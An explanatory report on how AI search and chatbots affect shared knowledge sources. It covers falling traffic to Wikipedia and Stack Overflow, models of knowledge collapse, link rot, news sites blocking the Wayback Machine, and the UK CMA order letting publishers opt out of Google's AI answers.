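The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, publishes a count of page views by people, after filtering out crawlers and other bots. In May 2025 the count showed a surge of readers in Brazil, who turned out to be bots built to look like people, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. Human visits had appeared steady until then, but when the Foundation improved its filter and recounted, they were down by about 8% on the year before.

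That figure covers every language and every cause, including people who now get information from social media, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI. It may also be slightly too high. The Foundation revised its count only from April 2025 onward, so if disguised bots were already inflating the 2024 figures, part of the fall comes from the new filter removing bots. But any bots the filter misses would hide a further loss of readers.

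Bots also keep Wikipedia's costs up even as fewer people visit. Wikipedia stores copies of popular pages to deliver them cheaply, but crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from its main data center. In a presentation on bot traffic, Wikimedia reports that bots account for 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic.

### How fewer readers could mean worse articles

The Wikimedia Foundation warns in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* that "with fewer visits to Wikipedia, fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content." It also expects fewer donors.

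Suppose a woman looks up her town on Wikipedia, sees that the article names the previous mayor, and corrects it. Another reader sees an appeal for money on the same page and gives ten dollars. If both had asked an AI system instead, the error would have stayed longer and the Wikimedia Foundation would have ten dollars less. Worse articles would also make AI answers worse. An AI system that retrieved the uncorrected article would give the wrong name to everyone who asked, and few of them would visit the page where they could fix it.

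Researchers have measured the first step of this loop, the drop in visits caused by Overviews, much better than the rest. There is also some evidence that volunteers write less when fewer people read their work. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2011 study by Zhang and Zhu, which found that contributors to Chinese Wikipedia outside mainland China contributed less after the site was blocked there and they lost much of their audience.

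Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*. They asked ChatGPT for the information in Wikipedia articles, then compared articles that closely resembled its output with articles that didn't. After ChatGPT came out, people engaged less with the articles it could most easily replace. But the evidence is weaker for editing than for reading, and editing matters more for the loop.

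Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not estimate whether lost visits led to fewer edits, and nobody seems to have traced worse AI answers to a decline in edits. The people who stop visiting may mostly be those who want a single date or name. If they seldom edit, Wikipedia could lose 5% of its search visits but far less than 5% of its corrections. Researchers at King's College London consider fears of Wikipedia's end exaggerated (King's College London, *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown but challenges remain warn researchers*). Neal Reeves, who led their study, still wants a new arrangement that gives Wikipedia more power over how AI companies use its material. The Foundation is worried enough to have presented a strategy on the subject at Wikimania, its 2026 conference (Claessens, 2026, *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?*).

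### A site that lost almost all its new questions

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions and other programmers answer them in public. Its decline has been far steeper than Wikipedia's. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
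| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

By October 24, programmers had asked another 808 questions that month. The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had more time to delete older ones, so the true decline is probably steeper.

AI can't explain all of the decline in Stack Overflow questions, because the number had already fallen by 47% when ChatGPT appeared. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) blames the strict moderation that began in 2014, when the site started closing or downvoting nearly half of new users' questions, which may well have driven beginners away. But that first fall took more than eight years, and the number fell by another 84% in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Moderation that had been strict since 2014 doesn't explain why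 the decline suddenly sped up.

Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also used difference-in-differences to separate AI from other causes. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), they compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and with two mathematics sites, where they expected ChatGPT to be a poorer substitute. Posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% relative to the other sites. In the version they published in 2024, the fall was 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. The drop was largest for the most widely used programming languages, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), as one would expect if people were asking a chatbot trained on many examples of those languages.

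That comparison is good evidence that ChatGPT caused part of the early fall, but it can't show how much of the later collapse AI caused. As chatbots improved and spread, they probably drew people away from the comparison sites too, so those sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI.

Not every online community has received fewer questions. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no drop in posts from people seeking information on Reddit, a large discussion site, and could rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. The main analysis ends before mid-2023, when protests closed many of Reddit's communities, so it is weak evidence about the effect of today's better chatbots. However, posting on Stack Overflow had already fallen considerably by then. Programmers may have found it unusually easy to take their questions to a chatbot because they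 can run the suggested code and see at once whether it works.

### Harder questions disappeared too

Some researchers see a benefit in the decline, because volunteers can spend their time on difficult questions if a chatbot handles the routine ones. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) used an AI system to grade 54,600 Stack Overflow questions as basic, intermediate or advanced. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before generative AI to 6.7% three years after it arrived. The code people posted with their questions also became more complex.

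The average question is now more difficult, but these are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. Combined with the monthly counts, they imply that programmers asked roughly 73,000 intermediate and advanced questions in November 2022 and about 3,900 in December 2025, a drop of about 95%.

Studies disagree on whether experts are leaving. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* describes earlier research in which newer users accounted for most of the decline while experienced contributors stayed active. But The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching, of the University of Auckland, followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. Both findings could be true at different times, since experts may lose interest once few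 questions are left to answer.

Stack Overflow says it is far from dead. Its head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that predictions of its death confuse "a change in how people access knowledge" with the loss of the knowledge itself. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025 in the company's surveys. The company now sells businesses a product for managing their internal knowledge and licenses its archive to AI developers.

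The old answers are still online, and AI systems have learned from them, so a programmer whose problem was solved ten years ago has lost nothing. However, when an update to a popular program causes a new error, the first person to solve it with a chatbot has no reason to post the solution. The next person may get the same help from the same chatbot, but there is no public page where a third person can point out that the fix creates a security hole. Some of this knowledge may move into official documentation or personal websites, so the drop in Stack Overflow questions may overstate how much the public has lost.

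### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Two theoretical papers ask how far such a process could go. Both use the term "knowledge collapse", but for different mechanisms.

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round of a computer simulation, 25 people decide whether to learn something. They can pay full price for a random sample from the whole curve, as if they had gone to an archive, or pay less for an AI sample that comes only from the middle. The 100 most recent samples form a second curve, which represents what the public knows. People earn more when their sample brings the public's curve closer to the true one, so they have a reason to look in the tails if everyone else is neglecting them.

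Peterson measures the gap between the two curves, which represents how far the public is from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. When AI draws cost the same as full ones, the gap at the end was 0.09. A 20% discount on AI draws more than doubled the gap to 0.22, and a 50% discount raised it to 0.40.

The result depends on AI leaving out the tails. In the main simulation, AI omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the center, which is almost half of the distribution. When Peterson let it cover everything within two standard deviations, the effect nearly vanished. People also did much better if they quickly noticed that rare knowledge had become valuable. The loss kept growing only when each new generation assumed that the public's current knowledge was all there was to know. Otherwise, the tails shrank for a while and then stopped shrinking.

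The Erdős searches are evidence against Peterson's main assumption, since an AI limited to the most common knowledge probably wouldn't have found a brief remark in a 1961 paper. But Sawhney and Sellke had told it to look for obscure work. Someone who asks a chatbot an ordinary question may still get the most common view, so the assumption may describe how people use AI better than it describes what AI can do.

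### The model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar

In the second model, from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), AI can do harm even when its advice is excellent. The model distinguishes general knowledge, which is useful to everybody, from knowledge of one's own situation. A doctor, for example, needs to understand how a disease works and also what is wrong with a particular patient. The model assumes that knowledge of one's own situation is worthless without general knowledge.

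People learn about their own situation and gain knowledge useful to others through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug to repair her own system also learns something that would help others, but she has little reason to consider that benefit when she decides how hard to work. In the model, AI gives her accurate advice about her own situation, so she needs less effort to get what she wants, and the community learns less from her.

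The stock of general knowledge, *X*, then changes from one period to the next like this:

next *X* = 1 / [*d* + 1 / (*X* + *c*)]

Here *c* is what people contribute, which depends on their effort and on how many people pool what they learn. *d* measures how fast the world changes, which makes old knowledge less useful. Suppose *X* is 4 and *d* is 0.05. If people contribute 1, next period's *X* is 1 / (0.05 + 0.2), which is 4 again, so knowledge holds steady. If they contribute nothing, *X* falls to about 3.3 and keeps falling.

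Less general knowledge also makes effort less rewarding, because people have less to combine it with. Whether this becomes a trap depends on how strongly people's effort responds to the reward, which economists call the elasticity of effort. An elasticity of 4 means that when the reward for a bit more effort drops by 1%, people cut their effort by about 4%.

In the model, an elasticity of 4 separates recovery from collapse when general knowledge is already scarce. If the scarce stock halves, people need only a quarter as much effort to maintain what remains. With an elasticity of 2, they cut their effort only by half, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge falls toward zero. Above 4, a community that starts with plenty of knowledge can keep it if AI advice is not too accurate. Past a certain accuracy, its knowledge collapses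 no matter how much it starts with.

Below 4, there is no such trap, but more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge. As AI improves, people are better off at first, because the advice is worth more than the knowledge they lose. Beyond some level of accuracy, further improvement makes them worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore show that a regulator could in theory help by making AI advice less precise.

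### What would make the collapse fail

Acemoglu and colleagues' result depends mostly on the assumption that general knowledge comes only from human effort, and that AI advice replaces this effort without producing any general knowledge itself. They relax this assumption in several ways. If AI also generates some new general knowledge, the stock no longer falls to zero, though it can still settle at a low level. If AI makes people much better at pooling what they learn, and this improves fast enough as its advice gets better, their proof that general knowledge is lost no longer applies. The trap also disappears if contributions to general knowledge don't depend at all on the effort people make for themselves, as when a salaried scientist does research regardless of what others do.

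AI systems already produce general knowledge in mathematics, such as the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that this is possible where a computer can check the result, but doubt that it extends to subjects where checking is slow or expensive. A chatbot also can't work out by reasoning alone that a town has a new mayor.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity the trap depends on. The paper also considers the proposed remedy politically infeasible. This is hard to dispute, because few patients would support making medical advice less accurate. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticizes the model for treating each generation as a group of identical people who learn, decide and disappear. In real communities, generations overlap and older people pass on what they know. She argues that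 accounting for this would change the conclusions about stability.

Better pooling of human knowledge is a remedy with fewer drawbacks, because in the model it always leaves people better off. But how the knowledge is pooled matters. In a later model, from *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, replacing several specialized systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject.

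Stack Overflow was a specialized way of pooling knowledge, and its decline may fit this part of the theory better than the part about effort. Programmers who no longer post questions may be working as hard and learning as much as before, but they no longer do it where others can read the result. AI companies could still pool some of that knowledge by training on people's conversations, but it would reach the public only through the companies' products, and nobody outside them could look up where an answer came from or correct it.

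## Dead links and the news sites that shut out the Wayback Machine

Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) found in *When Online Content Disappears* that 38% of web pages from 2013 were gone ten years later. Anyone who follows a link to check an AI answer may therefore find nothing there.

A reader who finds a dead link can paste the address into the Wayback Machine, a free service run by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library. The service has saved copies of web pages since 1996 and now holds more than a trillion. Since 2025, hundreds of news sites have barred the Archive's crawlers, and publishers usually cite AI as the reason.

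### How much of the web disappears

Chapekis and colleagues at Pew Research Center took about 91,000 web addresses for each year from 2013 to 2023 from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects regular snapshots of the web. In October and November 2023 they tried to open all of them, about a million in total. A quarter no longer worked. For 16% of the addresses, the website was still running but the page was gone, and for another 9% the whole website was gone. By autumn 2023, 8% of the pages from that spring and 22% of those from 2021 had disappeared.

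The Pew researchers counted a page as dead only if its domain no longer existed or the server returned one of nine error codes, such as 404. In doubtful cases they assumed the page was alive, including when a server was too slow to respond and when the reader saw a message that the page was missing but the server reported success (a "soft 404"). They didn't check for content drift, so a page whose text had changed completely also counted as alive. The true loss is therefore probably more than a quarter.

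In *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024) reported a much higher figure, with 64.7% of 27.3 million addresses dead when checked in 2023. The team, from Old Dominion University and the Internet Archive, took the addresses from the Wayback Machine's index, aiming for a million first saved in each year from 1996 to 2021. They counted a page as alive only if the server reported success after any redirects, so slow servers and all error codes beginning with 4 counted as dead. One of those codes, 403, means that the server refuses the request, and some websites send it to robots while showing the page to people.

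Older links fail more often, but age explains less of the gap than one might expect. Columbia Journalism Review reports that in a study of links in New York Times articles, about 36% failed in the Sports section, where the average link was nearly nine years old, and 13% failed in The Upshot, where the average was four. But among addresses that the Archive first saved between 2012 and 2021, Garg and colleagues found about 60% dead, while Pew's yearly figures for 2013 to 2021 average about 30%.

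The stricter definition must account for part of that difference, and the way each team chose its pages probably matters too. Pew's sample leans toward pages that last, because a page that stays up for ten years can appear in ten years of Common Crawl snapshots, while one that lasts three months may appear in none. Garg and colleagues chose addresses by the year the Archive first saved them, which gives short-lived pages a better chance of inclusion. Pew's figure is probably the better guide to whether a useful page found today will still be there in a few years.

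Both teams could also mistake a lost page for a live one. About 3.5 million of the addresses that Garg and colleagues tested redirected to a substantially different address, often the website's home page. If the home page opened, they counted the original page as alive, though they acknowledge that one could call it dead. In their sample, 489 addresses led to a YouTube video of a Rick Astley song that pranksters trick people into opening, known as "rickrolling".

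News articles sit deep inside a website, and such pages disappear fastest. A newspaper can keep the same home page for decades while its stories disappear. Among the dead addresses whose lifespan Garg and colleagues could estimate, the median home page had lasted 8.8 years and the median deeper page 1.3 years. These figures leave out every page that was still alive, so a typical page lasts longer than this.

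AI had very little to do with these dead links. Both teams checked the pages in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT was released, and many had disappeared long before.

### What the Archive saves out of a hundred pages

Neither of those studies asked whether a reader could still find the dead pages in an archive. Pew gave the Internet Archive its data so that Sawood Alam, who leads research on the Wayback Machine, could look. The data include the general sample and also links from news sites, government sites and Wikipedia, 5.4 million addresses in all. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten*, from April 2026, gives the result. For every 100 pages, it comes to this:

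| | Copy in the Wayback Machine | No copy |
|---|---|---|
| Page still online | 56 | 18 |
| Page dead | 16 | 10 |

A reader can open 74 of the 100 pages without an archive, and 90 with the Wayback Machine, which has copies of 16 of the 26 dead ones. Alam calls the 18 pages in the top right corner "endangered". They work today, but the Wayback Machine has no copies of them if their owners take them down.

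The Archive has saved about three in five of the dead pages, which make up 15% or 16% of all pages, live and dead. In *A Thank You to Journalists Supporting the Wayback Machine* (2026), the Archive understates this finding by giving roughly 15% as the share of lost pages it has rescued.

But that higher figure somewhat overstates how much the Archive saves. The Archive has added recent Common Crawl data to its collection, and Pew drew its general sample from Common Crawl, so the Wayback Machine has nearly every dead page from the last three years of that sample. The older years are a fairer test. Of every 100 pages from 2013, 38 were dead and the Archive had copies of about 15 of those, leaving about 23 that a reader couldn't recover there. Alam didn't search smaller archives, though, which must hold a few of the rest.

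Readers can often use a saved copy to recover what a page said on one day, but they have less chance of finding out when it changed. Garg and colleagues found that the Archive had visited the typical address in their sample seven times, and had visited 6.4 million of the 27.3 million addresses only once.

Still, the copies are useful beyond the Archive's own website. Chapekis and colleagues found that 54% of English Wikipedia articles had at least one dead link in their references. Volunteers' bots replace such links with links to archived copies, and by the Archive's count they have repaired more than 30 million on hundreds of wikis. Someone who checks a Wikipedia reference may therefore be reading the Wayback Machine's copy.

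Suppose a newspaper blocks the Archive and then publishes 100 articles, which disappear at the same rate as the pages in the table. The left-hand column would be empty because no article would have an archived copy. Of the 100 articles, 26 would be lost, compared with 10 pages in the table. The other 74 would still be online but would depend entirely on the publisher, compared with 18 in the table.

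This is a worst case, since other archives may have copies and publishers usually keep their own records. However, Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, recalls a senior researcher at The New York Times telling him that staff there had used archived material they couldn't find in the paper's own archives. News articles may also disappear at a different rate from the pages in Pew's data. Most articles from 2026 are still online, so readers today would hardly notice that the Archive has no copy, but they will notice it more each year if Pew's rates hold.

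If the newspaper closed, all its pages could go dead at once. More than a third of the dead pages in Pew's general sample were lost because the whole website had gone. In Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, Mike Masnick writes that the Rocky Mountain News shut in 2009 after 150 years, and that more than 2,100 newspapers have closed since 2004.

### From Reddit to the local papers

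Reddit was the first big site to restrict the Wayback Machine. In August 2025 it announced that the Archive could save only its home page, and no longer its discussions, comments or user profiles, according to SiliconANGLE's *Reddit says its blocking the Internet Archive to stop sneaky AI scrapers* (2025). The saved home pages list the day's popular headlines, which are of little use to anyone looking for what people wrote in the discussions.

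The New York Times followed at the end of 2025, when it used its robots.txt file to ask "archive.org_bot", one of the Archive's own crawlers, to stay away. The Intercept (2023) had already reported that the paper made the same request of "ia_archiver", though that crawler's connection with the Archive was unclear. The Times also confirmed to Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, that it was "hard blocking" the Archive's crawlers.

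The Guardian took a milder approach after its staff saw in server logs how often the Archive's crawler visited. As WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) explains, the paper still lets the crawler in but has its articles filtered out of what the public can look up. The Guardian's home pages and topic pages remain visible. The Financial Times blocks all bots from its paywalled stories, which are most of what it publishes, so the Wayback Machine usually has only the free ones.

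Nieman Lab's Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez broke the story in January 2026. They used a database of robots.txt files from 1,167 news sites and found that 241, about a fifth, named at least one of four crawlers associated with the Archive. Most of the 241 sites (87% in the January article, about 80% in a later one) belonged to USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, which means that far fewer than 241 publishers had made this decision.

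Deck and Tameez (2026) report in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* that 382 news sites were limiting access by May. Of these, 342 were local, and 93% of the 382 were in the United States. USA Today Co. had been joined by McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing, which are also among the seven largest local news publishers in the country.

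The increase of 141 sites in about four months overstates how fast the blocking spread. Between the two counts, Deck and Tameez learned that a crawler called Heritrix also belongs to the Archive and added it to their list. They also found some sites by checking robots.txt files that weren't in the original database, so some of the 141 may have been blocking the Archive in January without being counted. The total is more reliable than the increase, but the full number is probably higher because nobody has checked every local news site in the country.

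Counts like these can also include sites that block crawlers the Wayback Machine doesn't use. Graham told Nieman Lab that it doesn't use "ia_archiver", "ia_archiverbot" or "ia_archiver-web.archive.org". Deck and Tameez still counted the last of these because publishers list it believing it belongs to the Archive. A site that names only that crawler has tried to shut out the Archive but failed. Originality AI, a company that detects AI-written text, found 23 major news sites blocking "ia_archiverbot", another of the crawlers Graham says the Archive doesn't use. That figure has been widely repeated, and WIRED cites it.

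*Help save Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by signing this petition* (Sandlin, 2026) listed The New York Times, USA Today and The Atlantic in June among the publishers still blocking the Wayback Machine. By then, more than 200 journalists had signed a statement supporting the Archive. One of them, B.J. Mendelson, edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with few news outlets left, and relies on old stories from local papers that have closed or barely survive. He wrote that without the Archive his work "would be incredibly difficult to do."

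### Asking a crawler to leave, or locking it out

These publishers have used three different methods, and a reader loses something different with each.

A line in robots.txt is only a request. A company that wants the text can ignore it, while a careful library will honor it, so it may keep out the Internet Archive without stopping the scrapers that worry the publisher.

With a hard block, the publisher's server refuses to send the page. The server can recognize a crawler by its stated name, network address or behavior. The Archive would then get nothing even if it ignored robots.txt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, singles out The New York Times for using such technical measures.

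Both methods affect only future copies. A publisher can also have the Archive hide the copies it already has. A Wayback Machine search for the Des Moines Register, a USA Today Co. paper in Iowa, returns the message "Sorry. This URL has been excluded from the Wayback Machine." This is worse for readers than a block that began in 2025, because they lose the older pages too. But it may be better for a historian fifty years from now, if the Archive has kept the copies and can show them again. The Guardian's arrangement has the same advantage, because its articles can still reach the Archive, though the public can't see them there.

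### What publishers fear and how the Archive answers

Many publishers already block AI companies' own crawlers, such as OpenAI's, but those crawlers can still read the Archive's copies of the same articles, because the copies are on a different website with different rules. Nick Heer points out in Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* that neither the Archive nor the scrapers apply the original site's robots.txt rules to the archived copy.

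A New York Times spokesperson gave this as the paper's reason and complained of "unfettered access to Times content" without authorization. Robert Hahn, the Guardian's head of business affairs and licensing, was more worried about the Archive's API, which lets programs request data in an orderly form. He thought it an obvious place for an AI company to connect its machines, and called the Wayback Machine itself "less risky". Nicholas Thompson, who runs The Atlantic, called the Wayback Machine an amazing resource but expected AI companies large and small to end up with anything in it.

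Sites also have a financial reason to shut out the Wayback Machine, since no one will pay much to license material that can be copied from the archive for free. The New York Times and the papers owned by MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles, and Reddit sells AI companies access to its posts.

As of May 2026, no news publisher had confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company had copied its work from the Wayback Machine. The Guardian told Nieman Lab that it had documented no such case and was acting as a precaution. But a spokesperson for Reddit, which isn't a news publisher, described "instances where AI companies violate platform policies" and scrape data from the Wayback Machine, according to beSpacific's *Reddit will block the Internet Archive*.

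The Internet Archive, on a help page last updated in June 2026, calls the publishers' concerns "unfounded" and quotes Deck in support. But Deck said only that publishers had acted out of fear and couldn't point to direct evidence, which doesn't show that no copying took place. A publisher would also struggle to detect such copying, because when a scraper takes an article from the Archive, the request goes to the Archive's servers, where the newspaper can't see it.

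Graham replied to the publishers in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). He wrote that the Wayback Machine is for human readers, and that his staff limit download speeds, filter traffic and respond to new scraping patterns as they appear. The need to respond to new patterns suggests that scrapers do try to download from it. He also told Nieman Lab that the Archive's terms allow people to use its collections only for scholarship and research. Those terms won't stop a company that ignores robots.txt, so the technical limits matter more, but outsiders have no good way to judge how well those limits work.

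EFF compares the blocking to a newspaper publisher announcing that libraries may no longer keep copies of its paper. It argues that the Archive doesn't build commercial AI, and that copying pages to preserve them and make them searchable is fair use, which US copyright law permits without the owner's consent. It reports that Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million news articles in the Archive, and that archived pages are often the only record of a story's original text after somebody edits or removes it.

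The comparison is apt in describing the loss to readers, but the two cases differ in practice. A library that bought a newspaper had its own copy, which the publisher could not take back, whereas the Archive has to fetch each page from the publisher's server. Even if EFF is right that the Archive may lawfully copy what it can reach, that doesn't oblige a publisher to give it access.

Masnick, in Techdirt, argues that the blocks won't stop AI training. He is probably right about companies with other ways of getting the text, though the Archive might still be the easiest source for a small one. His better argument is that if the most careful newspapers shut the Archive out while content farms and conspiracy sites don't, someone who looks back at 2025 will find little of the newspapers' work and plenty from the other sites. An AI system that searches the archived web in twenty years would have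 the same lopsided material.

A commenter on Masnick's article, who runs websites and has spent years fighting AI crawlers, suggested that publishers give the Archive a private feed of their articles under embargo, so that copies exist but nobody can read them until later. This would keep articles from 2026 out of the bottom right corner of the table and cost publishers very little in lost licenses, but it wouldn't help Mendelson, who needs old local stories now.

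### The World Factbook

Valuable sources can also disappear with no known connection to AI. On February 4, 2026, for example, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) removed the World Factbook, its free reference work on the world's countries, which students, teachers and journalists had cited for decades.

The old addresses redirected visitors to another page on the CIA's website instead of producing an error, so a person who followed a footnote about the population of Chad arrived at a page without that figure. Such an address counts as alive under both Pew's rules and those of Garg and colleagues, and a link checker would report no problem.

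Volunteers put copies of the Factbook online. They could do this because works of the US government generally have no copyright in the United States, and because earlier editions were easy to get. The Des Moines Register, however, holds the copyright to its articles. If the paper closed, whoever bought the rights could sue a volunteer who republished its archive. So readers may lose less when a government deliberately removes a famous reference work than when a local newspaper shuts out the Wayback Machine as a precaution, as long as somebody has a copy of the reference work and may share it.

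The volunteers can't supply the next edition. The figures for Chad in their copies will stay as they were when the CIA stopped updating them, so a reader who finds a copy in 2030 will need to check its date.

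## The UK order that lets websites opt out of Google's AI answers

A newspaper can keep its articles out of ChatGPT by blocking OpenAI's crawlers, without losing its place in Google's results. It used to have no similar way to keep them out of Google's AI answers. Googlebot collects pages for both the ordinary results and AI Overviews, so a site that blocked it would have disappeared from the search engine that handles over 90% of general searches in the UK, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*.

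On June 3, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let websites opt out of its AI features while staying in its ordinary search results. The CMA calls this a world first. It hopes publishers will use the choice to negotiate better terms with Google, but a site that opts out alone may lose its link in the AI answers and gain nothing.

### What Google has to do

The order's legal basis is the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets the CMA give a company "strategic market status" if it has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance there. Google received that status for general search on October 10, 2025. The CMA doesn't have to show that Google acted anti-competitively. Once a company has the status, the CMA can impose rules on its conduct, as long as they are proportionate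 and serve one of the law's aims, such as fair dealing. The order was the first set of rules the CMA had imposed on any company, and it lasts until October 10, 2030, unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* sets out the rules in nine paragraphs. Anyone who puts content on the web counts as a publisher, so a gardener with a blog has the same rights as the BBC. Publishers can be in any country, because the rules on AI answers apply whenever Google shows those answers to people in the UK.

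Google must let publishers withhold their pages from "grounding", which means using pages to write and check a particular answer. It must also let them withhold pages from training, including fine-tuning (further training that adjusts an existing model). According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the decision that explains the order, Google objected that fine-tuning had nothing to do with lost visits and that a ban could make its systems worse at ranking the withheld pages. The CMA sided with publishers, who feared that Google would otherwise fine-tune its models on pages it could no longer use for grounding. However, Google doesn't have to remove what its models have already learned from a page.

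Google must not push a site down the ordinary results for opting out. It also must not get the withheld pages another way, such as by paying another company to crawl the site. The CMA allowed Google to keep using open-source datasets because anyone can use them, although many publishers complained that the legality of some of these datasets is unclear. Two weeks later, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) added a broader duty to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including inside AI features.

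The rules on attribution matter most to readers. Google must take "reasonable steps" to credit publishers clearly and accurately in AI answers and to give users a clear way to open the source. The CMA's draft guidance had referred to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer. The CMA dropped the phrase after Google objected that it would be hard to tell which sources did, and that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant links. The CMA also gave up a plan to make Google publish accuracy figures for its answers, partly because Google's competitors would not have to do the same. Google only has to explain how it checks and measures accuracy.

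Publishers also wanted a way to get corrections when an AI answer misrepresents them. The CMA decided that this would be too burdensome, given the number of websites in Google's index, and noted that publishers can withdraw the affected page. That protects the publisher's name, but the false statement may stay in the answer if another site repeats it. The CMA says it may judge attribution partly by how often links appear and how many there are, which wouldn't show whether the linked pages support the answer.

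According to the press release, Google had nine months to make all the changes, but most of the rules took effect after six, on December 3, 2026. The only exception is the control for individual pages, which Google must provide by March 3, 2027. Google had argued that such a control would require constant recrawling and confuse users. The CMA saw no evidence of extra crawling and pointed out that Google already offers page-by-page settings for other purposes.

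Google must send the CMA a compliance report every six months for the first year, then once a year if the CMA is satisfied. Each report must include data on how publishers use the controls. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a version without confidential material, so outsiders should eventually learn how many sites have opted out.

### What Google has released so far

PPC Land's *Google says letting publishers skip AI Overviews is a huge engineering challenge* reports that in February 2026 Sulina Connal, who manages Google's news partnerships in Europe, called an opt-out from AI Overviews a "huge engineering project". Less than four months later, on the day of the order, Google began testing an opt-out with some website owners in the UK. By August 31 it had released the control to all websites worldwide, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). The order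 requires the control only for answers shown in the UK.

The control is a setting in Search Console, Google's free tool for website owners. Every site is included by default. According to Google's help page *Search generative AI control*, an owner can exclude a whole site or set a different rule for part of it, so a newspaper could exclude its recipes but not its news. Changes usually take a day or two to take effect. The setting doesn't affect AI training, which owners control separately through Google-Extended.

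One setting covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI summaries in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, so a publisher can't leave AI Overviews but stay in AI Mode. Many publishers had asked for separate settings, but the CMA thought these would make the choice more complicated and wasn't convinced they were necessary. In June, a publisher told Digiday that he feared Google would tie Discover to the opt-out, since many publishers now depend on Discover for visitors (*Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use*).

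At first, Google told publishers only how often their pages appeared in AI answers, so they couldn't tell how many visits they would lose by opting out. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Chris Dicker, whose company owns the product-review site Trusted Reviews, as saying that "everyone is holding off". Google added click counts on December 1, two days before the deadline. *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (Merca2, 2026) reports that publishers worldwide can see these figures. The figures combine AI Overviews and AI Mode, as the order permits.

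The order also requires Google to label visits that come from its AI features. Publishers can use these labels to compare how long such visitors stay and whether they subscribe. That would let websites test the claim by Google's Liz Reid that AI features send them better visitors, without relying on Google's definition of a good click.

### What one site gains by leaving

Suppose a website run by pharmacists earns its money from advertising and is the first ordinary result for 1,000 searches about sertraline and ibuprofen. Each search also shows an overview at the top of the page, which links to the pharmacists' site among others. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the first result got 0.12 clicks per search when it was below an overview and 0.23 when the researchers hid the overview. At those rates, the site would get 120 visits with the overview and 230 without it. Suppose also that the link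 inside the overview brings 10 more visits, which is close to the 8% of clicks that such links supplied in the experiment.

| | Visits from the ordinary result | Visits from the overview | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site stays in | 120 | 10 | 130 |
| Only this site opts out | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| So many sites opt out that no overview appears | 230 | 0 | 230 |

If only the pharmacists opt out, Google can still write the overview from the NHS and Patient.info. Google warns site owners on its help page that content from other sites will remain and "may appear similar to yours". The woman with the headache reads much the same advice and puts her phone away, and the pharmacists have lost 10 visits. They would get the extra 100 only if nearly every other good source opted out too, and the tax-funded NHS has little reason to. This is why Agarwal and Sen doubt that an opt-out will bring publishers'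 visitors back.

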